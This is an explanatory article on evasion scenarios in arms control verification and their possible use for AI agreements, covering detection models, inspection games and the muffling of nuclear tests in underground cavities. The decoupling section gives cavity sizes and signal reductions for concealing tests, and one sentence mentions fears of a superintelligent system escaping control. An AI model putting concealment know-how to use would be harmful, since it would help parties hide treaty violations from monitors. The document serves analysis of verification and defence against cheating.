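# Evasion scenario analysis in arms control verification and its use for agreements on AI

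## What an evasion scenario is

An evasion scenario is a step-by-step account of how a party could secretly violate an agreement and what it would gain, spend and risk by doing so. Negotiators, intelligence analysts and weapons laboratories have written such scenarios since the late 1950s, first for nuclear tests and later for missiles, chemical weapons and biological weapons. They use the scenarios to judge whether an agreement's monitoring is good enough and which inspections are worthwhile. In 2025 and 2026, researchers made the first attempts to do the same for international agreements that would limit artificial intelligence (AI) development.

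The method has shaped real treaties. In the 1970s and 1980s, Americans who distrusted the Soviet Union worked out elaborate scenarios in which it might build and keep more missiles than a treaty allowed. According to *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf, 2011), a report for the US Congress, American negotiators then sought monitoring provisions that would expose those schemes. They did so for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a class of missiles, and for the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991, which cut long-range ones.

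### The vocabulary of verification

Monitoring means collecting information about what a party does, such as by photographing a missile base from a satellite. Verification means judging from that information whether the party is complying, as when officials conclude from the photographs that the base holds no more launchers than the treaty permits. Some writers use "verification" to include monitoring, as in *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. The narrower sense is more useful here because two governments can look at the same photographs and disagree about whether a party is complying. Treaty language may be vague and evidence incomplete, and political leaders make the final decision.

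Monitoring also produces false alarms, which are innocent events that look like violations. Making the system less sensitive reduces false alarms but lets more real violations go undetected, as the physicist Allan Krass describes in *Verification*, a 1985 book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

National technical means are a state's own satellites, seismometers and other sensors, which it uses without the other side's help, such as an American early-warning satellite that detects the heat of a Russian missile launch. The United States and Russia would run these systems even without a treaty. In an on-site inspection, inspectors visit a place in the other state. For instance, American inspectors visited Soviet missile bases and compared what they saw with the numbers the Soviet Union had reported.

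A challenge inspection is an on-site inspection that a party demands at short notice because of a suspicion. The best-known version is in the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a research centre in California, explains that any member may request one at any site in another member's territory, declared or undeclared. Under the convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the host learns the exact location at least 12 hours before the inspectors land in the country, and it has up to 108 hours after they land to let them inside the perimeter. A host that uses every hour therefore has about five days between learning the site and letting the inspectors in, although within 12 hours of their arrival it must start recording the vehicles that leave the site.

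Managed access means inspection under rules that let the host protect secrets unrelated to compliance. For example, the host of a challenge inspection may cover a sensitive machine or log off its computers. It must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it hid has nothing to do with chemical weapons.

A signature is an observable trace of an activity. An underground explosion sends out seismic waves, a missile leaves a hot exhaust plume, and a factory that buys unusual equipment leaves purchase records. Much of a cheater's work is suppressing signatures or making them look like traces of legal activity.

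### Two kinds of nuclear verification

Most experience with verification comes from nuclear weapons, where the word refers to two rather different tasks. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, the nuclear policy analyst Panda (2026) complains that writers on AI often shift from one meaning to the other.

The first job is safeguards, the inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out on civilian nuclear programmes in states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. Inspectors look for diversion (the removal of nuclear material from peaceful use), secret production inside declared plants, and material and activities that the state has not declared. The IAEA's threshold, called a significant quantity, is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb. For plutonium, it is only 8 kilograms.

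The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, agreed to limit weapons that both openly possessed. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) explains that they set up no independent body to rule on violations. Each side collected its own data, judged the other's compliance and took its complaints to a joint commission. In the early 1980s, the United States saw the Soviet Union building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed such radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward. The United States raised the matter in the commission in 1983. The Soviet Union at first replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, but eventually admitted the violation and returned to compliance.

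A scenario written for safeguards transfers poorly to arms control between nuclear-armed states, and the reverse is also true. Under safeguards, the cheater wants a first bomb, so a few kilograms of fissile material are a disaster. Between two states with thousands of warheads each, a handful of extra missiles changes little, and Podvig and Woolf doubt that even the Krasnoyarsk radar had much military value. The places to search also differ. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that the IAEA's earlier system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to a weapon despite inspections, and governments then strengthened the system considerably.

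### The parts of a scenario

A complete evasion scenario has seven parts, and their order follows the cheater's own planning.

1. The forbidden gain is what the cheater wants and the agreement denies it. Planners care most about a significant violation, one large enough to change the balance the agreement protects. The gain may be finished weapons. It may also be a stock of parts for a breakout, a rapid move from compliance, or from hidden preparation, to a significant violation.
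2. The evasion route is one distinct way round the agreement, such as an undeclared site or the misuse of a declared one.
3. The steps are everything the cheater must do along that route. The IAEA gives an example with three: divert spent reactor fuel, extract the plutonium at a declared plant without reporting it, and turn it into metal at a secret location.
4. Each step has its signature, and some steps have several.
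5. Suppressing a signature has a cost in money, time or performance. A state can muffle a nuclear test by firing it in a large underground cavity (decoupling), but first it has to dig the cavity. Woolf adds that concealment can lower the cheater's own confidence that the weapon will work.
6. The monitoring side has some chance of detecting each step, and detection takes time. The IAEA estimates that a prepared state needs one to three months to turn plutonium in used reactor fuel into bomb components, but only one to three weeks if it starts from a pure plutonium compound. An inspection every two months might therefore catch the first cheater in time and miss the second.
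7. The last part is the response that detection brings. The other party may ask for an explanation, build up its own forces to cancel the gain, or leave the treaty. If it would do nothing, detection costs the cheater very little.

Suppose two towns share a lake and agree to fish it with ten boats each. One town wants the catch from two more boats (the gain) and plans to hide them in a cove (the route). It has to buy timber, build the boats, fish, and sell the catch (the steps). Timber orders, lanterns on the water and a glut of fish at the market would all reveal the cheating (the signatures), so the town buys its timber far away, fishes in the dark and sells the surplus at a distant market, which halves its profit (the cost). Someone from the other town who walks the shore every Sunday would still probably find the cove within two months (the chance and time of detection). The other town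 would then launch two extra boats of its own (the response), leaving the cheating town with fewer fish in the lake and a debt for timber.

### Why planners start from the cheater's best plan

Edmunds and Strait (1989) quantified part of this structure in *A Network Methodology For Evaluation Of Treaty Verification Options*, written at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory. They drew every route to a forbidden weapon as a path through a network of steps. For each step, experts estimate the probability that the cheater gets through it undetected. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing a route undetected is the product of the probabilities for its steps.

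In their simplest example the cheater can make components by method A (0.8) or B (0.9), assemble them by method C (0.7) or D (0.6), and must then deploy the weapon (0.9). That leaves four routes:

| Route | Calculation | Chance of staying undetected |
|---|---|---|
| A, C, deploy | 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 | 0.504 |
| A, D, deploy | 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 | 0.432 |
| B, C, deploy | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 | 0.567 |
| B, D, deploy | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9 | 0.486 |

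A cheater who has studied the monitoring will choose B and then C, so the planner should use the figure for that route, 0.567, rather than the average of the four, which is about 0.50. Averages suit hazards that do not react to precautions, such as engine failures, but a state that means to cheat has read the treaty, knows where inspectors may go, and plans around them.

The cheater also changes its plan when the monitoring changes. Edmunds and Strait analysed a larger case, an imaginary treaty limiting small Soviet missiles. They assumed that a 20 per cent excess was the smallest of military importance. The best route to hidden missiles began at a declared factory for motor cases, the outer shells of the rocket motors, and had a 0.576 chance of staying undetected. They then added tags and exit checks at that factory, which cut the chance of getting illegal cases out unnoticed from 1.0 to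 0.6. If the cheater had kept using the declared factory, its overall chance would have dropped to about 0.35. But its best plan was now to use a secret factory, so the chance fell only to 0.457. A further check on what entered the motor assembly plant had no effect, because it made cheating harder at the declared factory, which the cheater had already abandoned.

These probabilities are invented for illustration, and even a real study would have to rely on expert judgement for them. The lesson about switching does not depend on the exact values. A new check helps only to the extent that it lowers the cheater's chance of success on the best remaining route, and that reduction may be much smaller than the reduction on the route the check was designed to block.

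The best scenario for a cheater depends on the military value of the weapons as well as on how well they are hidden. A cheater could skip flight tests to remove a conspicuous sign of cheating, but its own generals would then trust the missiles less. For that reason, Edmunds and Strait gave untested missiles half the value of tested ones.

Critics fear that this way of thinking has no natural stopping point. Krass mocked the "bizarre evasion scenarios" of people who could always imagine a cheater clever enough to beat any monitoring, and Panda warns the AI field against worst-case planning. The objection is fair when a scenario stops at the third part and only lists what a cheater might do. It is weaker when the analyst must also say what the concealment would cost, how long it would have to last and what the other side would do on finding out, because many ingenious schemes then turn out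 not to be worth attempting.

Whether a state wants to cheat is a separate question, and opinion on it has changed with politics. In 2002 the US defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, told the Senate that a new arms treaty with Russia needed no detailed verification measures because neither side had an interest in evading it. IAEA analysts map the technically plausible paths to a bomb in a given country without judging whether its government intends to follow one.

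### What an AI agreement would count

An agreement on AI also needs something that inspectors can count. Developers train an AI model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, often billions of them, until its outputs fit a vast set of examples or score well on set tasks. Compute is the computing work that goes into building or running AI, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation such as one multiplication. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> of these a second at the precision common in training, so 10,000 H100s working at 40 per cent of that speed for 100 days perform about 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Because newer chips are faster, analysts measure a mixed stock in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one H100. Most proposed agreements would count chips and the data centres that house them, because software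 is easy to copy and hide. Advanced chips are easier to count because they are physical goods from a few manufacturers, and large training runs gather thousands of them in buildings that draw a great deal of power. Nuclear safeguards concentrate on uranium and plutonium for a similar reason. Baker points out that this material is the hardest part of a bomb to obtain and, being rare and radioactive, is unusually easy to track. He estimates that inspecting AI data centres would cost roughly what states already accept for nuclear safeguards, or less, provided that ordinary commercial chips do not offer a way round the rules.

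## How much detection is enough to deter a cheater

No monitoring system catches everything, so a government that signs an arms agreement has to decide how much undetected cheating it can tolerate. In its preface to Krass's book, SIPRI calls total certainty unobtainable and asks what scale of evasion would matter militarily. The answer is partly a political judgement. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that Moscow offered three inspections a year for a nuclear test ban in 1963 while Washington wanted seven, and that neither number came from a technical expert.

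### From "any violation" to "effective" verification

The strictest standard is to detect any violation, however small. Milburn and Watman rejected this standard in *SALT II* (1979), a paper for a mock Senate hearing on the treaty of that name, which capped American and Soviet long-range missiles and bombers. They pointed out that no court could compel either country to obey, so the United States would gain nothing by proving a trivial breach. In their view, verification was worth having only because it protected the treaty's benefits.

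They defended the 1970s standard of "adequate" verification, which they defined as a chance of timely discovery high enough to deter a significant violation. American monitoring had to detect a secret attempt to build and suddenly deploy a strategically important number of weapons, as well as smaller trends that would show the Soviet Union preparing to abandon the limits.

In the 1980s, the Reagan administration replaced the standard of "adequate" verification with "effective" verification. *The Verification Issue*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, describes the new standard as more stringent and as a shift towards on-site inspection. The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988) reprints a speech that Paul Nitze, who had led the American delegation at the start of the INF talks, gave a week after the treaty was signed in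 December 1987. Nitze said verification is effective if it detects a militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond. He admitted that the Soviet Union could hide a missile somewhere on its territory, but argued that it could not keep up a significant force without testing missiles, training troops and maintaining bases, and that it could not do those things without being detected.

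The two definitions are worded similarly, but "adequate" depends on the cheater's calculation and "effective" on the victim's position. A one-in-three chance of exposure may be adequate if the cheater dreads the consequences, but it is hardly effective, because if deterrence fails, the victim will probably find out too late. Nitze's wording was still in use in 2010, when the Senate Foreign Relations Committee wanted the president to certify every year that the United States could effectively monitor New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, and would have timely warning of a breakout.

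### The cheater's calculation

Four quantities decide whether the risk of detection deters a violation. Let G be the gain from cheating successfully, C the cost of concealment, p the probability of detection before the gain arrives, and L the penalty that follows detection. If complying is worth zero, cheating does not pay when

(1 − p)G < C + pL

The left side is the gain from cheating (G) multiplied by the chance of not being caught (1 − p). The right side is the cost of hiding (C), which the cheater bears whether or not it is caught, plus the penalty (L) multiplied by the chance of being caught (p). Solving for p shows that cheating is deterred when p exceeds (G − C)/(G + L).

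The numbers below are invented, in arbitrary units.

| Case | G | C | L | p | Expected result for the cheater | Detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest gain, heavy penalty | 10 | 3 | 20 | 30% | 7 − 3 − 6 = −2 | over 23% |
| Huge gain, light penalty | 100 | 2 | 5 | 90% | 10 − 2 − 4.5 = +3.5 | over 93% |

So a 30 per cent chance of detection can deter in one case while a 90 per cent chance fails to deter in another. Timing also matters. If detection comes only after the cheater has secured its gain, its expected payoff in the modest case becomes 10 − 3 − 6 = +1, and a 30 per cent chance of detection no longer deters it.

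Governments have argued about how much a cheater would gain (G). In 2010 the State Department told Congress in a classified report that Russia would gain little from cheating on New START because American nuclear forces were so large. The Washington Times (2010) reported this assessment and an objection from the senior Republican on the Senate Armed Services Committee, who asked why the government should spend time and money negotiating a treaty that Moscow was expected to violate. The two positions are compatible, because a treaty can be worth having even if cheating is likely, provided the cheater would gain little.

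The p in the inequality is the cheater's own estimate. Leaders who are too confident in their concealment may cheat even when monitoring is excellent, and a state that overrates the other side's satellites may comply even when they would be unlikely to detect a violation.

### How repeated chances add up

A weapons programme gives the other side many chances to notice it. If each chance succeeds with probability p, and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one detection in n chances is

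1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

Monitoring that has a 10 per cent chance of detecting a violation each month will detect a three-month violation 27 per cent of the time, a one-year violation 72 per cent of the time and a two-year violation 92 per cent of the time. To reach the 93 per cent needed in the huge-gain case, the monitoring would have to run for 26 months before the cheater collected its gain. Slow programmes are therefore much easier to deter than fast ones.

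Milburn and Watman used the formula to defend SALT II. A new missile has to pass through research, development, testing, production and deployment, and the United States had at least a fair chance of detecting each stage except research. Even if the chance were only 0.5 at each of those four stages, the probability of the whole programme escaping detection would be 0.5<sup>4</sup>, or about 0.06. Since a major programme took at least about ten years, they thought a timely warning was extremely likely.

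Their calculation treats the four stages as independent, as Edmunds and Strait did with the steps in their network. In practice, failures often share a cause. A tunnel that hides a missile from one satellite photograph also hides it from later ones, and a spy who learns the satellites' schedule can help the cheater at every stage. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that the cheater has found a trick that defeats all four checks, and that otherwise each check independently works with a probability of 0.83. Each check still has an overall probability of about 0.5 of working, but the chance of at least one detection falls from 0.94 to about 0.60. Adding more checks that the same trick defeats can never raise it above 0.60.

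The remedy is to use sensors that fail for different reasons. Cloud blocks cameras but not radar, and infrared sensors work at night. Milburn and Watman stressed this variety, which makes their optimism more reasonable but does not justify multiplying the four probabilities as if they were independent.

False alarms accumulate too. If each check has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly flagging a compliant site, 50 independent checks have a 64 per cent chance of flagging it at least once. A government that treated every alarm as proof would soon accuse a compliant partner of cheating.

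### Inspection games

The formula assumes that the cheater does not react to the checks. Inspection games are mathematical models without that assumption, in which an inspector with few inspections faces an opponent who can see when the inspector has used one. Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, analysed the classic version in 1962. In his version, an inspector spreads a fixed number of inspections over a larger number of periods, and the inspected state may violate the agreement in at most one period. An inspection in that period is certain to catch the violation.

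The smallest interesting case has two periods and one inspection. The inspector scores +1 for catching a violation, −1 for a successful violation and 0 if none occurs, and the inspected state scores the opposite. These are the inspector's scores, depending on what each side does in period 1:

| | State complies in period 1 | State cheats in period 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects in period 1 | −1 | +1 |
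| Inspector saves the inspection | 0 | −1 |

The top-left entry is −1 because the inspector has no inspections left for period 2, so the state can cheat safely then. The bottom-left entry is 0 because the state knows an inspection is coming in period 2 and complies.

Any fixed plan fails because the state cheats in the other period. The inspector must therefore choose at random, with the probability that makes cheating and complying in period 1 equally good for the state. If the inspector inspects in period 1 with probability x, its expected score is −x when the state complies in that period and x − (1 − x) = 2x − 1 when the state cheats. Setting −x = 2x − 1 gives x = 1/3 and an expected score of −1/3. By the same reasoning, the state cheats in period 1 with probability 1/3. When both play this way, the state cheats successfully with probability 4/9, is caught with probability 1/9, and commits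 no violation with probability 4/9.

Tossing a coin to decide when to inspect would be worse for the inspector. The state would wait to see whether the inspection had been used and cheat only if it had, giving the inspector an expected score of −1/2. An unused inspection continues to deter, so the inspector should usually save it. A few inspections are less effective when spread over more periods. In Dresher's game over twelve months, one inspection gives the inspector an expected score of −0.85, three give −0.55 and six give −0.18.

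A heavier penalty can substitute for inspections. If catching a violation in the two-period game earns the inspector 8 points instead of 1, the game's value to the inspector rises from −1/3 to −1/10, even though the inspector inspects in period 1 only one time in ten.

These games assume that one side's loss is the other's gain. That is rarely true of arms control, where exposing a violation may wreck an agreement that both sides valued. In 1966 Michael Maschler dropped the assumption and let the inspector commit in advance to a random schedule. Suppose that the inspector loses half as much by catching a violation as by missing one, while the inspected state's scores stay the same. Without commitment, the state cheats in period 1 with probability 2/3, and the inspector's expected loss is 2/3. With commitment, the inspector announces that it will inspect in period 1 with a probability just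 above 1/3, but keeps the actual date secret. If the state believes the announcement, it does better by complying until the inspection has been used, and the inspector's expected loss falls to about 1/3.

Rudolf Avenhaus, Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir later surveyed the field, which by then covered tax audits and fare dodging as well as arms control. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extended Dresher's game to several violations of different value, such as a series of thefts that together supply enough nuclear material for a bomb. Suppose there are three periods and one inspection, and a state loses as much when caught at a theft as it would have gained from it. A state that needs one theft can then expect to gain half the value of success. If it needs two, and the first is worthless alone, it can expect only a quarter. The inspector's best schedule does not depend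 on how many thefts have already succeeded, so an inspector, who would not normally know that number, can still follow it.

The inspection games show when to inspect and why inspections should be unpredictable. They are much less useful for deciding where to look, because they assume that an inspection in the right period always succeeds. They also assume that a penalty follows detection.

### Detection without a response

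Fred Iklé, then an analyst at RAND, attacked that last assumption in "After Detection—What?" (*Foreign Affairs*, January 1961). He argued that governments had concentrated on whether they could detect a violation and paid too little attention to what they would do next. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, calls this the fundamental question of arms control compliance. In the inequality, L is zero if a cheater who is caught loses only the secret gain. Even a 90 per cent chance of detection then leaves an expected gain of a tenth of G, before subtracting the cost of hiding.

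Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, described what might make L large. World opinion may turn against the violator, and the injured country may respond politically. The injured country may also take military measures, either to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement or to go further. If it only restores that situation, a cheater that fails ends up roughly where it would have been without a treaty. The cheater has lost the treaty's benefits and the resources it put into the attempt, and it may be willing to risk that for a good chance at a large gain.

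A response also requires someone to decide that a violation has happened. Milburn and Watman argued that the United States need not wait for proof beyond reasonable doubt. It could ask for an explanation, demand a correction, or threaten to breach the same part of the treaty, and an evasive reply would itself be evidence. These steps work best between equals. The Carnegie Endowment (2010), discussing a world without nuclear weapons, conceded that smaller powers would hesitate to impose sanctions on a great power caught cheating, let alone attack it. Countries that now rely on nuclear weapons for protection would need convincing that somebody could stop a large state that broke out of the agreement.

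### Why states refuse the monitoring they need

More inspection could deter cheating by improving detection, but states often refuse it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that they refuse because access that reveals whether a state is arming also reveals where it is weak, and the other side can use that knowledge in a war or an arms race.

Their model has its own deterrence condition, for two states that deal with each other over many periods:

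δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

The right side is the temptation to cheat. Secret arming costs k and succeeds in a given period with probability λ. W is what the cheater can expect once armed, V is what it can expect if the agreement collapses first, and δ is the discount factor, a number just below 1. The left side is what the cheater stands to lose. S is the surplus that the two states share by avoiding an arms race or a war, and τ is the chance of detecting an attempt that has not yet succeeded. λ also appears on the left because the other state learns of any attempt that succeeds.

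An agreement needs closer monitoring when a state could gain more by cheating. Coe and Vaynman give the example of a state with advanced nuclear technology. A limit of one hundred weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a secret bomb changes the balance of power far more when nobody is supposed to have any.

The condition sets a minimum for τ, and the danger of exposure sets a maximum, above which the monitoring side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. A deal is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states could always find a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the victim would see a violation at once and be no worse off than if it had never signed.

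Britain between the world wars had a low ceiling on how much inspection it would accept. Its Admiralty objected to international inspection partly because some of its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. If France found out, it would have reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The great powers did agree to limit large warships, which take years to build and which spies and newspapers could count without inspectors.

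Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them when sanctions ended. Inspections that could have proved the suspension would have covered Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that both concealed weapons work and protected him. The United States was supporting efforts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Recordings of his meetings show officials worrying that the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction as a sign that it was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

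The Iraqi case also shows a gap in the model, which assumes that monitors may miss cheating but never suspect an innocent state. In Iraq, the damaging error was a false suspicion. States that fear such errors may need more access than the model's minimum implies, or a way to show their innocence without giving full access. Coe and Vaynman suggest a third-party monitor that reports only whether a state is complying, but both sides would have to trust it.

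### Should planners assume the worst?

Panda and his co-author James McKeon, who warn against worst-case planning, observe that the more a technology might change the world, the harder it is for governments to stop worrying about the worst outcomes. American planners never entirely lost their fear of a Soviet first strike. In AI, the corresponding fears are that a superintelligent system will escape control and that a rival will cross some decisive threshold first.

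The Arms Control Association's *New START Verification* (2010) gives a reason to resist such fears. Without verification, each side's military planners prudently assume the worst about the other's forces. Verification lets them lower those estimates, which saves money and eases tension in a crisis. A government that rejects an agreement because its monitoring is imperfect may end up knowing even less about its rival and having more reason to fear it.

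The best reply is that the gain from cheating, though small for a few hidden missiles, may not be small in AI. Daley notes that some nuclear agreements rested on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability, and that an AI race may offer no such basis if a large enough lead proves lasting and decisive. A cheater who won such a lead could perhaps prevent any response, so G would be enormous and L would apply only if detection came early. As in the huge-gain case, 90 per cent detection might then be too little. The Heritage Foundation's *Verification and the New START Treaty* argues that a poorly verified agreement can also leave a country worse off than having no agreement, because a false sense of security slows its other preparations.

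This reply justifies pessimism about the stakes and the cheater's choice of route, but not about every unknown fact. Whether the cheater's tunnels are deep enough, its engineers good enough and its officials discreet enough are matters of evidence. If an analyst assumes the worst one-in-ten case on each of five independent questions, the chance of facing such an opponent is one in 100,000. An agreement designed to stop that opponent may require more access than any state would grant.

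## How a cavity muffles an underground nuclear explosion

Since 1959, people debating whether a country could cheat on a nuclear test ban have repeatedly disputed how much a large underground cavity can weaken the seismic waves from a nuclear explosion. The decoupling factor is how many times smaller the seismic signal is than that of the same explosion packed tightly in rock. Physicists have predicted factors as high as 700, but one nuclear test in a small cavity produced a signal twice as strong as a packed explosion would have. Much of this variation comes from differences in the cavity, the rock and the frequency of the waves.

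### From crushed rock to an elastic wall

In a tamped explosion, as the National Academy of Sciences' *CTBT Monitoring Capability* (2002) defines it, there is little or no space between the device and the surrounding rock. The shock vaporises the nearest rock, crushes the rock beyond it and cracks the rock beyond that. It weakens as it spreads, until at a distance called the elastic radius the rock only flexes and springs back. Murphy and Barker (1995), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Seismic Characteristics*, explain that the strength of the low-frequency seismic waves is proportional to

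P × r<sup>3</sup>

where r is the elastic radius and P is the pressure there. For tamped explosions at a given depth, P depends only on the rock, so the signal grows with the size of the damaged zone.

A cavity puts air between the bomb and the rock. The pressure of a strong shock falls roughly with the cube of distance in air but only with the square in rock. If the cavity is large enough, the shock is too weak to damage the wall when it arrives. The elastic zone then begins at the wall, so r is the radius of the cavity, which is much smaller than the elastic radius of a tamped explosion.

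Such an explosion is fully decoupled, but it still produces a seismic signal. Most of its energy heats and compresses the gas in the cavity, and the gas pushes the wall outward a little. The strength of the signal depends on the yield (the energy released) and the rock, but not on the size of the cavity. This is because the signal is proportional to the gas pressure times the cube of the cavity's radius, and the pressure is proportional to the yield divided by the cavity's volume. If the radius doubles, the pressure falls to an eighth and the cube of the radius rises eightfold, so the signal stays the same.

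### How large the cavity must be

The weight of the rock overhead squeezes a deep cavity, which helps the cheater. Most rocks are strong in compression and weak in tension, so the wall survives as long as the gas does not push outward too hard. A rule named after Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, limits the pressure on the wall to half the pressure of the overlying rock, or ½ρgh, where ρ is the rock's density, g the acceleration of gravity and h the depth. For salt with a density of 2,200 kilograms per cubic metre, at a depth of 1 kilometre, the limit is about 107 atmospheres. The National Research Council's *Dealing with Evasive Underground Nuclear Testing* (2012) calculates that a 1-kiloton explosion would raise the pressure to about 100 atmospheres in a salt cavity of 25 metres radius at that depth. (A kiloton is the energy of about 1,000 tons of TNT.)

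Early test-ban negotiators in Geneva worked with a similar figure. Latter, Martinelli and colleagues (1960), in *The effect of plasticity on decoupling of underground explosions*, call it the Geneva specification: 70 cubic metres of cavity for each ton of yield. One kiloton then needs 70,000 cubic metres. The radius of a sphere of volume V is (3V/4π)<sup>1/3</sup>, which gives 25.6 metres. Since the volume grows in proportion to the yield, the radius grows with its cube root:

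r ≈ 25.6 × W<sup>1/3</sup> metres, with the yield W in kilotons

| Yield | Volume needed | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 kilotons | 35,000 m³ | 20 m |
| 1 kiloton | 70,000 m³ | 26 m |
| 5 kilotons | 350,000 m³ | 44 m |
| 10 kilotons | 700,000 m³ | 55 m |
| 100 kilotons | 7,000,000 m³ | 119 m |

These radii are approximate. For 5 kilotons in salt at about 900 metres, the National Research Council cites a radius of only 37 metres. Small disagreements about the radius matter because increasing it from 20 to 25 metres for a 1-kiloton test doubles the volume. A shallower cavity has to be larger because less rock presses on it.

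### What a factor of 70 does to the magnitude

Most discussions assume that full decoupling reduces the amplitude of ground motion by a factor of 70, a figure that comes from an American nuclear test in 1966. Each unit of seismic magnitude represents a tenfold change in amplitude. The base-10 logarithm of 70 is 1.85, so a factor of 70 lowers the magnitude by about 1.85 units.

For tamped explosions in hard rock in geologically stable regions, Murphy and Barker use the relation

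magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 log<sub>10</sub> W

A tamped 1-kiloton test has a seismic magnitude of 4.45, and full decoupling reduces it to 2.6. For a 10-kiloton test, the magnitude drops from 5.2 to 3.35. In geologically active regions, where the Earth's upper mantle absorbs more of the energy, all four magnitudes are about 0.4 lower.

The reduction is also equivalent to dividing the yield by 70, so a fully decoupled 1-kiloton explosion looks like a tamped one of about 15 tons, and a 10-kiloton explosion looks like one of about 150 tons. This holds only if the two explosions are at the same depth, because the signal is then proportional to the yield. The formula above has a slope of 0.75 instead of 1 because testers usually buried larger bombs deeper, where less of the energy turns into seismic waves.

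According to the National Research Council, a 70-kiloton test could not escape detection by passing for a 1-kiloton test, though the same arithmetic has led many people to believe it could. A 70-kiloton explosion cannot be fully decoupled, and even if it could, the international monitoring network would confidently detect a 1-kiloton signal.

### The theory of 1959 and the first chemical tests

In March 1959, before anyone had tried muffling a nuclear explosion in a cavity, a panel advising the White House reviewed several ways of hiding underground tests and judged the cavity the most promising. The panel included Latter and the physicist Hans Bethe. *Memorandum From Berkner to Killian*, by the panel's chairman, Lloyd Berkner, reports a calculation comparing an ideal cavity in hard rock with Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton tamped explosion in Nevada. Rainier had moved the rock 15 centimetres at a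 distance of 110 metres. The calculated signal from the cavity was about 700 times smaller.

If the planned seismic network could detect explosions of 5 kilotons, a cavity that weakened the signal 700 times would in principle conceal 3.5 megatons, although the panel thought the size and cost of the hole made this very difficult. The panel formally concluded only that a cavity could weaken the signal by a factor of "ten or more". One Nevada test had already produced a signal ten times weaker than another of similar yield, without anyone trying to weaken it. The panel also listed unknowns, including how often rock has cracks that gas pressure could open. It could not explain why its method predicted a shock 30 times weaker than the ground shock observed from explosions in the air. It asked for a series of chemical explosions, followed by full-scale nuclear ones.

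In the same month, Latter and three RAND colleagues arrived at a factor of about 300 by comparing an explosion in a cavity in salt or hard rock with a tamped one in tuff, the soft volcanic rock at Rainier. The first experiment, Cowboy, followed later in 1959. Its teams fired conventional explosives in a salt dome, with eight charges in two spherical cavities and nine tamped for comparison. Latter (1960) reported in *Concealment of Underground Explosions* that the cavities were 3.7 and 9.1 metres across and about 240 metres underground, and that the charges ranged from 9 to 900 kilograms.

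The Cowboy experiment showed that the principle works, but analysts have given different figures for the factor by which the cavity reduced the seismic waves. Latter gave 120 for the charges that did not strain the cavity wall beyond its elastic limit. *Use of Large Cavities to Reduce Seismic Waves from Underground Explosions*, a journal paper on the experiment, gives 100. A later analysis put the factor at about 70.

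The experimenters also overloaded the smaller cavity and were surprised by how much decoupling remained, since some had expected it to vanish as soon as the wall stopped behaving elastically. A charge about 15 times the elastic limit lowered the decoupling factor only to about 30, and a charge twice as large still gave a factor of 10 to 15. Latter concluded that a cheater could fire 20 kilotons in a cavity meant for 1 or 2 kilotons without the network then under discussion detecting it.

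Soviet scientists ran a similar series in the summer of 1960 at a uranium mine in Kirghizia, now Kyrgyzstan. *Further Studies of the Seismic Characteristics of Russian Explosions in Cavities* (Murphy, Kitov and colleagues, 1996) describes 10 tamped charges and 12 in cavities, each of 0.1, 1 or 6 tons, set off in limestone 290 metres down. The 0.1-ton charges gave about the same ground motion in spheres of 1.8, 2.9 and 4.9 metres radius, as the theory predicts once a cavity is large enough. Long, narrow chambers muffled the explosions about as well as a sphere of the same volume, which helps a cheater because tunnels are much easier to dig than large spheres.

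The measured factor in Kirghizia was only about 25 for a 1-ton chemical charge in the middle of a sphere, and about 10 for a charge placed a metre from the wall of a larger sphere. The figure of 25 comes from a single usable recording of the cavity explosion, and the same team had earlier published 50 because of a calibration error. Tests with chemical explosives may also understate how much a cavity would muffle a nuclear explosion. In computer simulations, Murphy and colleagues reproduced the factor of 25 for the chemical charge and obtained 50 to 60 for a nuclear explosion of the same yield in the same cavity.

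### The nuclear tests

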